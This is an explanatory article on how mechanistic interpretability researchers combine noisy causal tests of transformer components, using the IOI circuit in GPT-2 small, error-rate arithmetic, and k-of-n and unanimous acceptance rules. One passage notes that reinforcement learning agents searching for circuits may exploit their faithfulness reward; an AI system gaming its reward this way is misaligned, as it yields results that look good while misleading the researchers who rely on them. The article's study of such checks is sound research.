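# Alternatives to all-or-nothing pass rules for combining causal tests of neural network components

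## Causal tests on model components and the errors they make

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network through its parts and the computations they carry out. Most of this work is on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A researcher picks one behaviour, such as completing a certain type of sentence correctly, and looks for the components responsible. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on while the network runs. It can be a single neuron, an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, or an edge, which carries one part's output to another part. A circuit is a set of components that the researcher claims carries out the behaviour.

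To test whether a component matters to a model's behaviour, researchers change the component's output during a run and measure how much the behaviour changes. They can make this change in several ways, and the results often disagree, so an attention head can look indispensable in one test and irrelevant in another. Listing the heads that matter therefore requires a rule for combining the results into one verdict. The strictest rule accepts a component only if it passes every test. Whether a more lenient or graded rule does better depends on what the tests measure and how often they give wrong results.

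### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Researchers usually try out causal tests on a small task in GPT-2 small, an old, small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and later researchers have tried out their own methods on the same task.

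To run a causal test one needs a number for how well the model performs. For every possible next word the model computes a raw score, the logit, which it then converts into a probability. The usual behaviour score for IOI is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

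The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use that signal to turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John", so the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.9, a name mover head, is in the tenth layer. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model reads.

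### The tests, step by step

The oldest test is ablation. An experimenter runs the model on a prompt, replaces a head's output with an uninformative value, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and measures the drop in logit difference. The replacement value is called the ablation baseline, and variants of the test use different baselines.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the model. Later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and if they do, zeroing the head does damage unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts kept the rest of the sentence but used three unrelated names, as in "When Ruth and Peter went to the store, Anna gave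 a drink to". Averaging removes information that varies across the set, such as which name the head is passing on, and preserves what stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

Resample ablation takes the replacement value from a run on one other prompt. If that prompt is a deliberately altered counterpart of the original, the procedure is also called noising. Here the clean prompt is the original sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt is the sentence about Ruth, Peter and Anna. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores the output of every head. The researcher then runs the clean prompt, replaces the output of the head under test with its stored corrupted value, and lets everything downstream recompute. The effect is the clean logit difference minus the patched one.

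Denoising works in the opposite direction. The researcher stores the outputs from the clean prompt, runs the corrupted prompt, and restores one head's output to its clean value. The effect is the gain over the corrupted run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides this gain by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Activation patching is the common name for both directions.

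Ablation and noising test whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour suffers when the component is removed. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient, meaning that it restores or sustains the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against treating noising and denoising as mirror images. On 1,000 prompt pairs, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that noising head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 0.294, while denoising it raises the logit difference by 2.575. The effects differ in size because the two interventions estimate different quantities.

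Patching a head changes what it sends to every downstream component, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through another head. Path patching separates the two cases by running the clean prompt and sending the corrupted value only along chosen paths, such as from one head straight to the logits, while the other heads keep their clean values. When Wang and colleagues did this for every head, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers, caused especially large drops in the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two normally work against the right answer. They then worked backwards, looking for heads that influence the name movers, and then for heads that influence those heads.

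Researchers can also test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour survives. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the other attention heads and left the rest of the network intact, the circuit's 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which is the 87% often quoted for this circuit. This tests whether the set is sufficient but provides little information about any single head. To test one head, they removed it from the circuit, usually along with similar heads that might compensate for its loss, and measured how much its own removal added to the damage. Every head shifted the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some did not shift it by much more.

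All of these procedures cost at least one extra run of the model per component and per prompt. That is bearable for 144 heads and ruinous for the edges of a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of noising from a gradient, that is, from the rate at which the logit difference changes as the component's output moves:

estimated effect ≈ (clean output − corrupted output) × gradient of the logit difference

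Outputs are lists of numbers, so the product is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that the version for edges scores every edge in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass. To do this, it assumes that the model responds in a straight line between the two values. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, which helps where the response curves.

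A component can pass all of these tests and still be of little interest if the model needs it for everything. A component is specific to a behaviour if intervening on it affects that behaviour much more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity on six tasks and five models. For each task, they ablated its own circuit and then the other tasks' circuits. With circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) and scored by integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. Their necessity test has a control that deserves wider use. Removing any large set of components hurts a model somewhat, so they subtract the damage done by ablating a random set of the same size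 and mix of component types.

### Why the results are noisy

The number each test above returns depends on more than the component, partly because of sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact noising effects for the edges of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

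By the square-root rule, averaging over 100 prompts reduces a spread of half the mean to a twentieth of the mean. The remaining error hardly matters for a component with a large effect, but it can change whether one near the cut-off passes. Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompts 100 times and rebuilt the circuit each time using gradient methods. Across their models and tasks, two such circuits shared on average only 56% of the edges that appeared in either.

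Results are less consistent when the prompts are reworded. In the same experiments, circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by about 80%. But Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found two groups of sentence templates for a single grammar task whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They extracted a circuit from each prompt separately, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over a data set first, which may explain some of the difference. Different edges also don't always mean a different mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated the same extraction on a copying task and got different edges each time, but the circuits worked about equally well.

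Testing on more prompts does not correct for a badly chosen baseline. A clear example uses a toy transformer compiled from a known program, so the function of each part is known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge looks useless, while zero ablation destroys it, so the edge looks essential. Neither result is a mistake. They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and a researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of that task.

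The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues re-measured the IOI circuit, and its score fell when they used resample instead of mean ablation. It rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, reaching a median well above 100% in one configuration. The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Vaidvanathan and colleagues rank head 5.5 second of 144 heads by noising when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. If the corruption only swaps the names, so that one still occurs twice, the head drops out of the top 26, because it helps to detect repeated names and the prompt still contains one. Studies also tend to reuse one baseline for several tests, so a poor choice can distort the results of all of them.

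Redundancy makes the baseline harder to judge. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name mover heads began to supply the name. Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find these backups, and how well it works depends on the value that replaces the head's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that a ranking by single ablation places a backup head above a non-backup head with probability 0.60 when the replacement is zero and 0.75 when it is the mean, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

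The result of a causal test also depends on the metric. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of IOI sentences. The right name is the model's top choice among all words in roughly 80% of cases, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The average probability of the right name is 49%. A head that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference but can change the probability a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because heads add to it more or less linearly, whereas the same boost of 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also describe how the logit difference can mislead. The model usually favours the wrong name on a corrupted prompt, so a patch that breaks the model and flattens its output raises the logit difference and looks like a recovery.

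The last choice is the threshold an effect must meet to count as a pass. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect, averaged over 500 prompts, is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. Li and Subramani keep a fixed top percentage. The search algorithm ACDC, as Barez and colleagues describe it, deletes every edge whose effect falls below a set number. These rules build in different assumptions about how many components there are to find. By Chebyshev's inequality, no more than a quarter of the heads can pass the two-standard-deviation rule, however the effects are distributed. A few very large effects also increase the standard deviation, which makes it harder for other heads to pass. Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibrating against data.

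Zhang and Nanda's experiments show the combined effect of these choices. They looked for 13 heads from the main classes of the IOI circuit by denoising one head at a time, with probability as the metric. When they corrupted the prompt by exchanging names, they detected 6 of the 13. When they instead added random noise to the repeated name's internal representation, they also detected 6, but not the same 6.

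### Error rates and a standard example

A test with a threshold works like a medical screening test and can be described in the same terms. Suppose each head either has the causal role in question or does not.

- **Sensitivity** is the chance that a test passes a component that has the causal role.
- **False positive rate** is the chance that it passes a component that does not.
- **Base rate** is the share of all components that have the role, before any testing.
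- **Likelihood ratio** is how much more probable a result is if the component has the role than if it does not. For a pass it equals sensitivity divided by false positive rate. For a fail it equals (1 − sensitivity) divided by (1 − false positive rate).

Lowering the threshold lets more components through, causal or not, so sensitivity and false positive rate rise together. Both rates depend on the test's baseline, metric, prompts and threshold, not just on whether it uses "noising" or "mean ablation". Calculating them also requires a correct answer to compare against. If the circuit of Wang and colleagues is treated as correct, Zhang and Nanda detected 6 of its 13 heads, a sensitivity of 0.46, and reported no detections outside it. This is only a rough guide, since Wang and colleagues also found their heads by patching.

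The rules are easier to compare on a hypothetical model with stipulated numbers. The model has 144 heads, of which 24 have the causal role and 120 do not. The base rate is one in six, and the number of causal heads is close to the 26 in the IOI circuit. A researcher has three tests, each with sensitivity 0.8 and false positive rate 0.1. Once the researcher knows whether a head is causal, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. Real tests on the same model will seldom be independent in this way.

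On average, any one of the tests sorts the heads like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal heads | 19.2 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Other heads | 12 | 108 | 120 |

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and a fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Although the test is fairly good, only about 62% of the heads that pass it are causal, because the base rate is low. There are five times as many heads without the role as with it, so even a low false positive rate lets a fair number of them pass.

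If a researcher runs all three tests on every head, about 100 heads pass all three or fail all three. The other 44 or so pass some tests and fail others. On average, between 11 and 12 of these are causal, which is nearly half of all the causal heads in the model. The researcher sees only the passes and fails, and must use them to decide which heads to include in the circuit.

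## The case for requiring every test to pass

The unanimous rule accepts a component only if it passes every test, so it rejects all components with mixed results, including any that are causal. The argument for accepting that loss is that a causal claim often asserts several things at once and is false if any one of them is false.

### Claims with several parts

The claim that head 9.9 supplies the indirect object's name in IOI implies that the head is necessary for the behaviour, sufficient to restore it and specific to it.

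A circuit can have one of these properties without the others. Li and Subramani built circuits at two levels of detail and found opposite faults. In circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, typically 89% of the components found on a single prompt also belonged to the task's overall circuit, but these circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. But only about 4% of the neurons found on one prompt belonged to the overall circuit. Both kinds of circuit passed the necessity test on most tasks, so a researcher who ran only that test would have accepted both.

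Relying on a single sufficiency score is also risky. Researchers often rank circuits by faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

The risk grows when a search optimises the score directly. In *MechRL* (2026), reinforcement learning agents search for circuits, and an agent may reach high faithfulness by exploiting its reward. The paper therefore also checks whether the circuit contains the components that human researchers had already found, whether ablating it destroys the behaviour, and whether it works better than a random circuit of the same size.

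### Intersection-union tests

The statistical theory behind the unanimous rule comes from quality control. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980, a technical report published as a journal article in 1982) uses the example of upholstery fabric, which must meet standards for strength, colourfastness, fire resistance and so on. The buyer tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Each test has error level α, which means that a fabric below the standard for one property passes that test with probability at most α.

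The null hypothesis, the assumption the buyer tries to refute, is that the fabric misses at least one standard. Statisticians call the procedure an intersection-union test because the null is a union of ways to fail, and the buyer rejects it only at the intersection of the passes, when the fabric passes every test.

Someone who runs many tests usually has to make each one stricter, because the chances of error add up. Berger shows that this procedure needs no such correction. Suppose the fabric is unacceptable because it burns too easily. The buyer can accept it only if it passes every test, including the one for fire resistance, and it passes that one with probability at most α. The other tests can only lower the probability further. In general:

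P(accept, if standard i is unmet) ≤ P(pass test i, if standard i is unmet) ≤ α

The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent. This is useful because the errors of causal tests on a model may be correlated in ways that nobody has measured.

Under mild conditions the bound is also exact. The probability of a wrong acceptance approaches α when the fabric just misses one standard and easily meets the rest. Berger uses a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under stricter conditions, no other rule with the same error level accepts good products more often, among rules where a better measurement never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Most rules that anyone would want to use have this property.

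This is a strong argument for unanimity when each test checks a different part of the claim. If those conditions hold, a more lenient rule of this kind can accept more true claims only by exceeding the error level. Brain-imaging researchers test the same kind of null, which they call the "conjunction null". The argument does not apply to requiring one method to select a component on every rerun, because all the reruns check the same property.

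### What the rule costs

In the standard example, where all three tests look for the same causal role, the unanimous rule gives, on average:

causal heads accepted = 24 × 0.8³ = 24 × 0.512 ≈ 12.3

other heads accepted = 120 × 0.1³ = 0.12

When every test must pass, about 99% of the accepted heads are causal, compared with 62% for a single test. But this rule misses nearly 12 of the 24 causal heads, while a single test misses about five.

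The figure of 0.12 assumes that the 120 other heads have none of the properties the tests measure. Suppose instead that the tests measure three different properties and that each head has two of them. Each head then passes all three tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064, so the rule would accept nearly 8 of the 120. If the two properties were pronounced enough to always be detected, it would accept 12, as many as a single test does. Berger's theorem guarantees only that each such head passes with probability at most 0.1. This guarantee applies to each head separately, so a researcher who wants few falsely accepted heads across a whole model still has to allow for the number of heads tested.

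Each added test lowers the share of causal heads that pass. With five independent tests of the same quality, the rule keeps about 8 of the 24, and with ten it keeps between 2 and 3. Keeping 80% of them through three tests would require each test to have a sensitivity of about 0.93. Unlike the error bound, these figures assume that the tests are independent. Without that assumption, the share that passes three tests of sensitivity 0.8 could range from 40%, if no head fails more than one test, to 80%, if the same heads fail every test.

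Drug regulators accept this loss when a treatment has to do several things. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term co-primary endpoints for outcomes that must all improve before a drug counts as effective. A trial of a migraine drug, for instance, may require it to both relieve the pain within two hours and remove the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Under the guidance, such a trial needs no correction for multiple tests, because there is only one way to succeed.

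It contrasts this with a burn treatment that would be worth having if it either closed wounds faster or reduced scarring. A trial of that treatment has two chances to succeed by luck. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false favourable result and the two tests are independent, the overall chance is about 5%. With ten such outcomes it is about 22%, so a correction for multiple tests is necessary.

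The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that co-primary endpoints make a trial less likely to succeed. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, it has a 64% chance of detecting both. The FDA recommends making the trial large enough to have about a 90% chance on each endpoint, and advises caution about using more than two. Some people had suggested relaxing the significance level for each endpoint from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07 to compensate for the lower chance of success. The FDA calls this "not acceptable" because it weakens the evidence on features of the disease that are each critical to the claim.

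Interpretability researchers can only partly adopt this remedy. Prompts are much easier to get than patients, and testing on more of them makes a test more sensitive when its main problem is sampling error. But more prompts won't help with a head like 5.5, which noising can miss because of how the researcher corrupted the prompt.

A researcher also needn't discard a head when a claim about it fails. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3*, part of an online scheme for grading claims about mechanisms, calls a claim "mechanistically supported" only if it meets standards for necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency and reliability. A claim that fails on specificity drops to a lower grade, "causally suggestive". Used this way, requiring every test to pass limits what a researcher may say about a component, and one with mixed results stays on record under a weaker description.

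The higher grades may be hard to reach. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because models spread a behaviour over redundant pathways. A full set of passes is also only as reliable as the tests themselves. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for the field to adopt shared guidelines for checking its results, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

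### Long's triangulation rule

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes accepting a whole circuit only if it passes tests of necessity, sufficiency and invariance. Invariance means that the circuit's effects persist when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The rule is designed for multilingual models, where a circuit may appear to track meaning but actually respond to the language of the prompt.

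Long's worked example is translation into French, where the model has to choose between masculine, feminine and gender-inclusive forms. The behaviour score measures how strongly the model favours the inclusive form. The researcher writes the same sentence in several source languages, each of which Long calls an environment. An automatic search proposes a circuit for each language, and the researcher then tests the circuits with four kinds of intervention:

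- **Necessity:** ablate the circuit. The score must fall by at least a set amount.
- **Sufficiency:** give the circuit its activations from a sentence with a different gender requirement. The score must move in the predicted direction by at least a set amount, and the patch must not distort the activations too much.
- **Stability:** give the circuit its activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language. The score must hardly move.
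- **Surface cues:** patch components that track the language itself. Again the score must hardly move.

The last two kinds together test invariance. Each intervention counts as 1 if the result is as predicted and 0 if it isn't. The triangulation score T is the average of these indicators over a chosen mixture of interventions. The rule accepts the circuits if T reaches a threshold η overall and also in every environment taken separately:

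accept if the lowest T(e) over all environments e is at least η

One language with a low score is therefore enough for rejection. The researcher runs the same procedure on placebo circuits, which are either random or built to predict surface features, and sets the threshold η so that only a small, chosen share of them pass.

The paper is a protocol that names the models, data sets and competing methods for an evaluation but reports no results. It is still unknown how many spurious circuits the rule would filter out and how many genuine ones it would reject.

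The rule is also less strict than its description suggests. It takes a minimum over environments but an average over kinds of intervention. Suppose necessity tests make up a share w of the mixture, and a circuit fails all of them while passing everything else. Its score is

T = 1 − w

so the rule rejects it only if η is greater than 1 − w. With four kinds in equal shares, the circuit scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 would accept it, even though removing it never harms the behaviour enough to count. The minimum over environments does not help, because with the same mixture in every language the circuit scores 0.75 in each.

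To reject every circuit that fails all tests of one kind, the threshold η would have to exceed 1 minus the smallest kind's share of the mixture. If one kind made up 10% of the mixture, η would have to be above 0.9, and a genuine circuit that behaved as predicted in 85% of all interventions would fail.

Calibration on placebos need not push the threshold that high. A random circuit with almost no influence on the score should fail the necessity and sufficiency tests, but it easily passes the stability test, which requires only that little changes. It may also pass the surface-cue test, which intervenes on other components. If the tests are weighted equally, such a placebo gets a combined score of about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 would exclude it without making any single test mandatory. A simple fix would be to score each kind of intervention separately and require the lowest score to reach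 the threshold too.

The choice of mixture is therefore part of the claim. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) makes this point about interventional scores in general, noting that changing how often the evaluator draws each intervention changes the claim under test.

### Which way the null points

Berger's guarantee requires each test to start from the assumption that the property is absent, so that a component passes when the evidence refutes that assumption. Some tests of circuits start instead from the assumption that the property is present.

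Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three tests of an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone should do as well as the full model. On a random prompt, each should have about an even chance of outscoring the other, and the test tolerates anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
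- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. The test compares the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing an edge that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in small transformers compiled from known programs. Two came from toy models trained on text: an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and a docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. The other two came from GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

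| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These verdicts follow the paper's main text. In the caption of its results table, however, a tick means a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse every verdict. The docstring circuit's one pass is also doubtful, because an appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits as minimal.

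None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models would pass under the unanimous rule. All four clearly fail the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three on 10% or fewer.

In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the ideal holds, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 30% of prompts, which is outside the tolerated range. If the researcher tries 10 prompts and the circuit outscores the model on 3, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true) is about 0.44, and the circuit passes. If it outscores the model on 60 out of 200, the p-value is below 0.01 and it fails. Any circuit that falls short of the ideal is therefore more likely to pass when the experiment is small or noisy.

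This may have helped the induction circuit, whose data set had only 40 sequences. In the independence test, the measured dependence was 0.001 to three decimal places for both this circuit and the IOI circuit. The induction circuit passed comfortably with a p-value of 0.669, while the IOI circuit's p-value was 0.01.

The direction of the null also determines which kind of error accumulates under the unanimous rule. When the null is that a property is absent, as in Berger's procedure and in drug trials, the chance of accepting a bad candidate stays at or below α, and the chance of missing a good one grows with every test. When the null is that the ideal holds, α limits the chance that a perfect circuit fails a given test. With three tests at α = 0.05, a perfect circuit can fail at least one of them up to 15% of the time, so correcting for the number of tests would protect good circuits. The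 chance of accepting a bad circuit depends on how often each test fails to detect a fault, which α does not limit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this error for the equivalence and independence tests.

They also ran more lenient tests with the null hypothesis reversed. In one, they tested whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and all but docstring passed when they came from the whole model. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed both versions despite failing every idealized test, partly because beating random circuits is much easier than being ideal.

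*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also counts an explanation as passing when a null hypothesis is rejected. The null hypothesis is that the explanation could have arisen from random computation, and the test applies the same interpretability method to randomised versions of the network. The number of randomised versions limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a stricter threshold requires more versions.

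A test can also keep a demanding standard and still require evidence that the circuit meets it. Asiaee sets a minimum for the average score and certifies a circuit only when the lower end of a confidence interval reaches it. Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and the observed average is 0.85. With 200 interventions, Asiaee's simplest 95% interval extends 0.096 on either side of the average, so its lower end is about 0.75 and the circuit isn't certified. With 800, the margin shrinks to 0.048 and the circuit passes, so more data now helps a good circuit. If a researcher tests every property this way and requires all of them to pass, Berger's bound applies again, and a circuit that falls below the minimum on any property has at most a 5% chance of acceptance.

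## Accepting a component that passes most of the tests

When several tests are meant to detect the same causal role, failing one of them is weak evidence against a component, but the unanimous rule rejects the component anyway. A k-of-n rule instead accepts any component that passes at least k of the n tests. Setting k = n gives the unanimous rule, and setting k = 1 accepts any component that passes at least one test.

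If the tests are independent and equally good, a head's chance of acceptance follows from the binomial distribution:

P(accept) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tests the head passes, and p is its chance of passing any one of them. For a causal head p is the sensitivity, and for any other head it is the false positive rate. With k = 2 and n = 3:

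sensitivity of the rule = 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

false positive rate of the rule = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Causal heads accepted (of 24) | Other heads accepted (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 19.2 | 12 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.992 | 0.271 | 23.8 | 32.5 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.896 | 0.028 | 21.5 | 3.4 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.512 | 0.001 | 12.3 | 0.1 |

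The 2-of-3 rule accepts more causal heads and fewer non-causal heads than a single test does. It gives about 6 wrong verdicts in total, compared with 12 for the unanimous rule and 33 for the 1-of-3 rule.

Adding tests also improves a voting rule, though it makes the unanimous rule worse. With five such tests, a 3-of-5 rule accepts an average of 22.6 causal heads and one non-causal head. With ten, a 5-of-10 rule averages fewer than one wrong verdict across all 144 heads.

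### Choosing k

The best k depends on which heads would enter the circuit if the rule became one step more lenient. In the standard example the heads divide like this:

| Tests passed | Causal heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 29.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 87.5 |

Relaxing the rule from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 adds 9.2 causal heads and 3.2 others, which is worthwhile unless a false acceptance is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a miss. Relaxing it further to 1-of-3 adds 2.3 causal heads and 29.2 others, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 12.7 times as bad as a false acceptance. A researcher making a shortlist for slower, more careful tests might choose 1-of-3, because those tests can remove wrongly accepted heads but won't be run on heads missing from the list. Someone about to edit the model based on the result has more reason to require all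 three passes.

Doctors face the same choice when they combine two diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the usual names for the two rules. "Believe the positive" means making the diagnosis if either test is positive, and "believe the negative" means making it only if both are.

The base rate matters as much as the costs. If both errors cost the same, 2-of-3 is the best of the three rules when between about 7% and 72% of the components are causal. Attention heads may well fall in that range, but edges often won't. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) searches for circuits in a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges. Suppose 1% of them, or 325, are causal, and the three tests are as good as before. The 2-of-3 rule would accept 291 causal edges and 901 others. The unanimous rule would accept only 166 causal edges but just 32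 others, so it would make far fewer errors overall.

Economists have worked out this dependence for committees. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derived the best size of majority from the members' ability, their number and the initial bias towards the status quo. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, use a model with all the quantities above: a prior probability, two error rates for each member, and separate losses for the two kinds of mistake. If all members are equally competent and their errors are independent, a k-of-n rule with the right k is at least as good as any other way of combining their votes.

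Weighted votes are worth considering when some members are more reliable than others, because equal votes waste information. In one example, two members are each wrong a third of the time and the third is never wrong. A majority vote is right in 8 cases out of 9, whereas letting the third member decide would always be right.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The classic argument for majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that voters make their errors independently and that each has the same chance, greater than one half, of voting correctly. Under those conditions, as the group grows (keeping its size odd to avoid ties), its chance of choosing correctly rises toward certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups are less likely to choose correctly.

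A causal test may be more accurate on causal components than on the rest, or less. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give a version of the theorem that allows for this. Votes need to be independent only given the true answer, and voters must be right more than half the time whichever answer is true. The tests in the standard example qualify, since they correctly classify 80% of causal heads and 90% of the others.

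Real tests may not meet Condorcet's requirement of one half. Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments had a sensitivity of 0.46. A majority of three independent tests of that quality would find 44% of the causal heads, a majority of five would find 43%, and the share would fall towards zero as more tests were added. But those experiments detected no heads outside the circuit, so a researcher could safely accept any head that passes at least one test (k = 1) and find 84% with three tests. Condorcet's requirement applies to simple majorities. A rule that requires some other fixed share of passes also becomes more accurate as tests are added, provided that share lies between the false positive rate and the sensitivity.

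Independence is harder to secure. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on CCTV footage. Jurors who rely on the footage will tend to make the same mistake, and adding jurors won't correct it. In the version of the theorem they find most plausible, larger groups do better on average, but their reliability levels off below certainty. Causal tests that share a corrupted prompt can have the same problem.

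Tests can also disagree systematically. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test for the Covid virus and a test for antibodies against it. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the infection may have cleared and the PCR test is likely to be negative. A doctor who required both tests to be positive would miss many people whom one of the tests would have detected, far more than the binomial formula predicts.

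### Stability selection

Two recent interpretability methods use votes, but they count repeated runs of one procedure rather than different tests. One adapts stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) developed in *Stability Selection* for problems with far more candidate variables than observations.

One of their examples concerns the genes that affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces, with 4,088 candidate genes and 115 samples. A standard method for such problems, the lasso, fits a regression in which most coefficients are exactly zero and selects the genes with nonzero coefficients. The selected genes can change a lot when the data change a little. Stability selection therefore runs the lasso on about 100 random halves of the samples and keeps the genes selected in a large share of the runs, with a cutoff usually between 60% and 90%.

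To see whether this helped, Meinshausen and Bühlmann scrambled the measurements of all but six genes, so that any other gene the method picked would be a mistake. Only three of the six stood out from the scrambled genes in an ordinary lasso fit, compared with at least four when they used stability selection.

They also proved a limit on the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2c − 1) × m)

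where m is the number of candidates, q is the average number that a run selects, and c is the cutoff. For 144 heads, with 24 selected per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 5 false heads. With a cutoff of 0.6 it is 20, which is little use. To bring the limit down to one false head at the stricter cutoff, each run could select at most 10 heads, fewer than half of the causal ones. The formula is kinder to edges: if each run selects 325 of 32,491, the limit at a cutoff of 0.9 is about 4.

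The proof assumes that the original method does no worse than guessing, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the irrelevant candidates are exchangeable, so that the method is equally likely to pick any of them. The second assumption seems unlikely to hold in a transformer, where the method will wrongly select a head that supports every task far more often than a head that does almost nothing.

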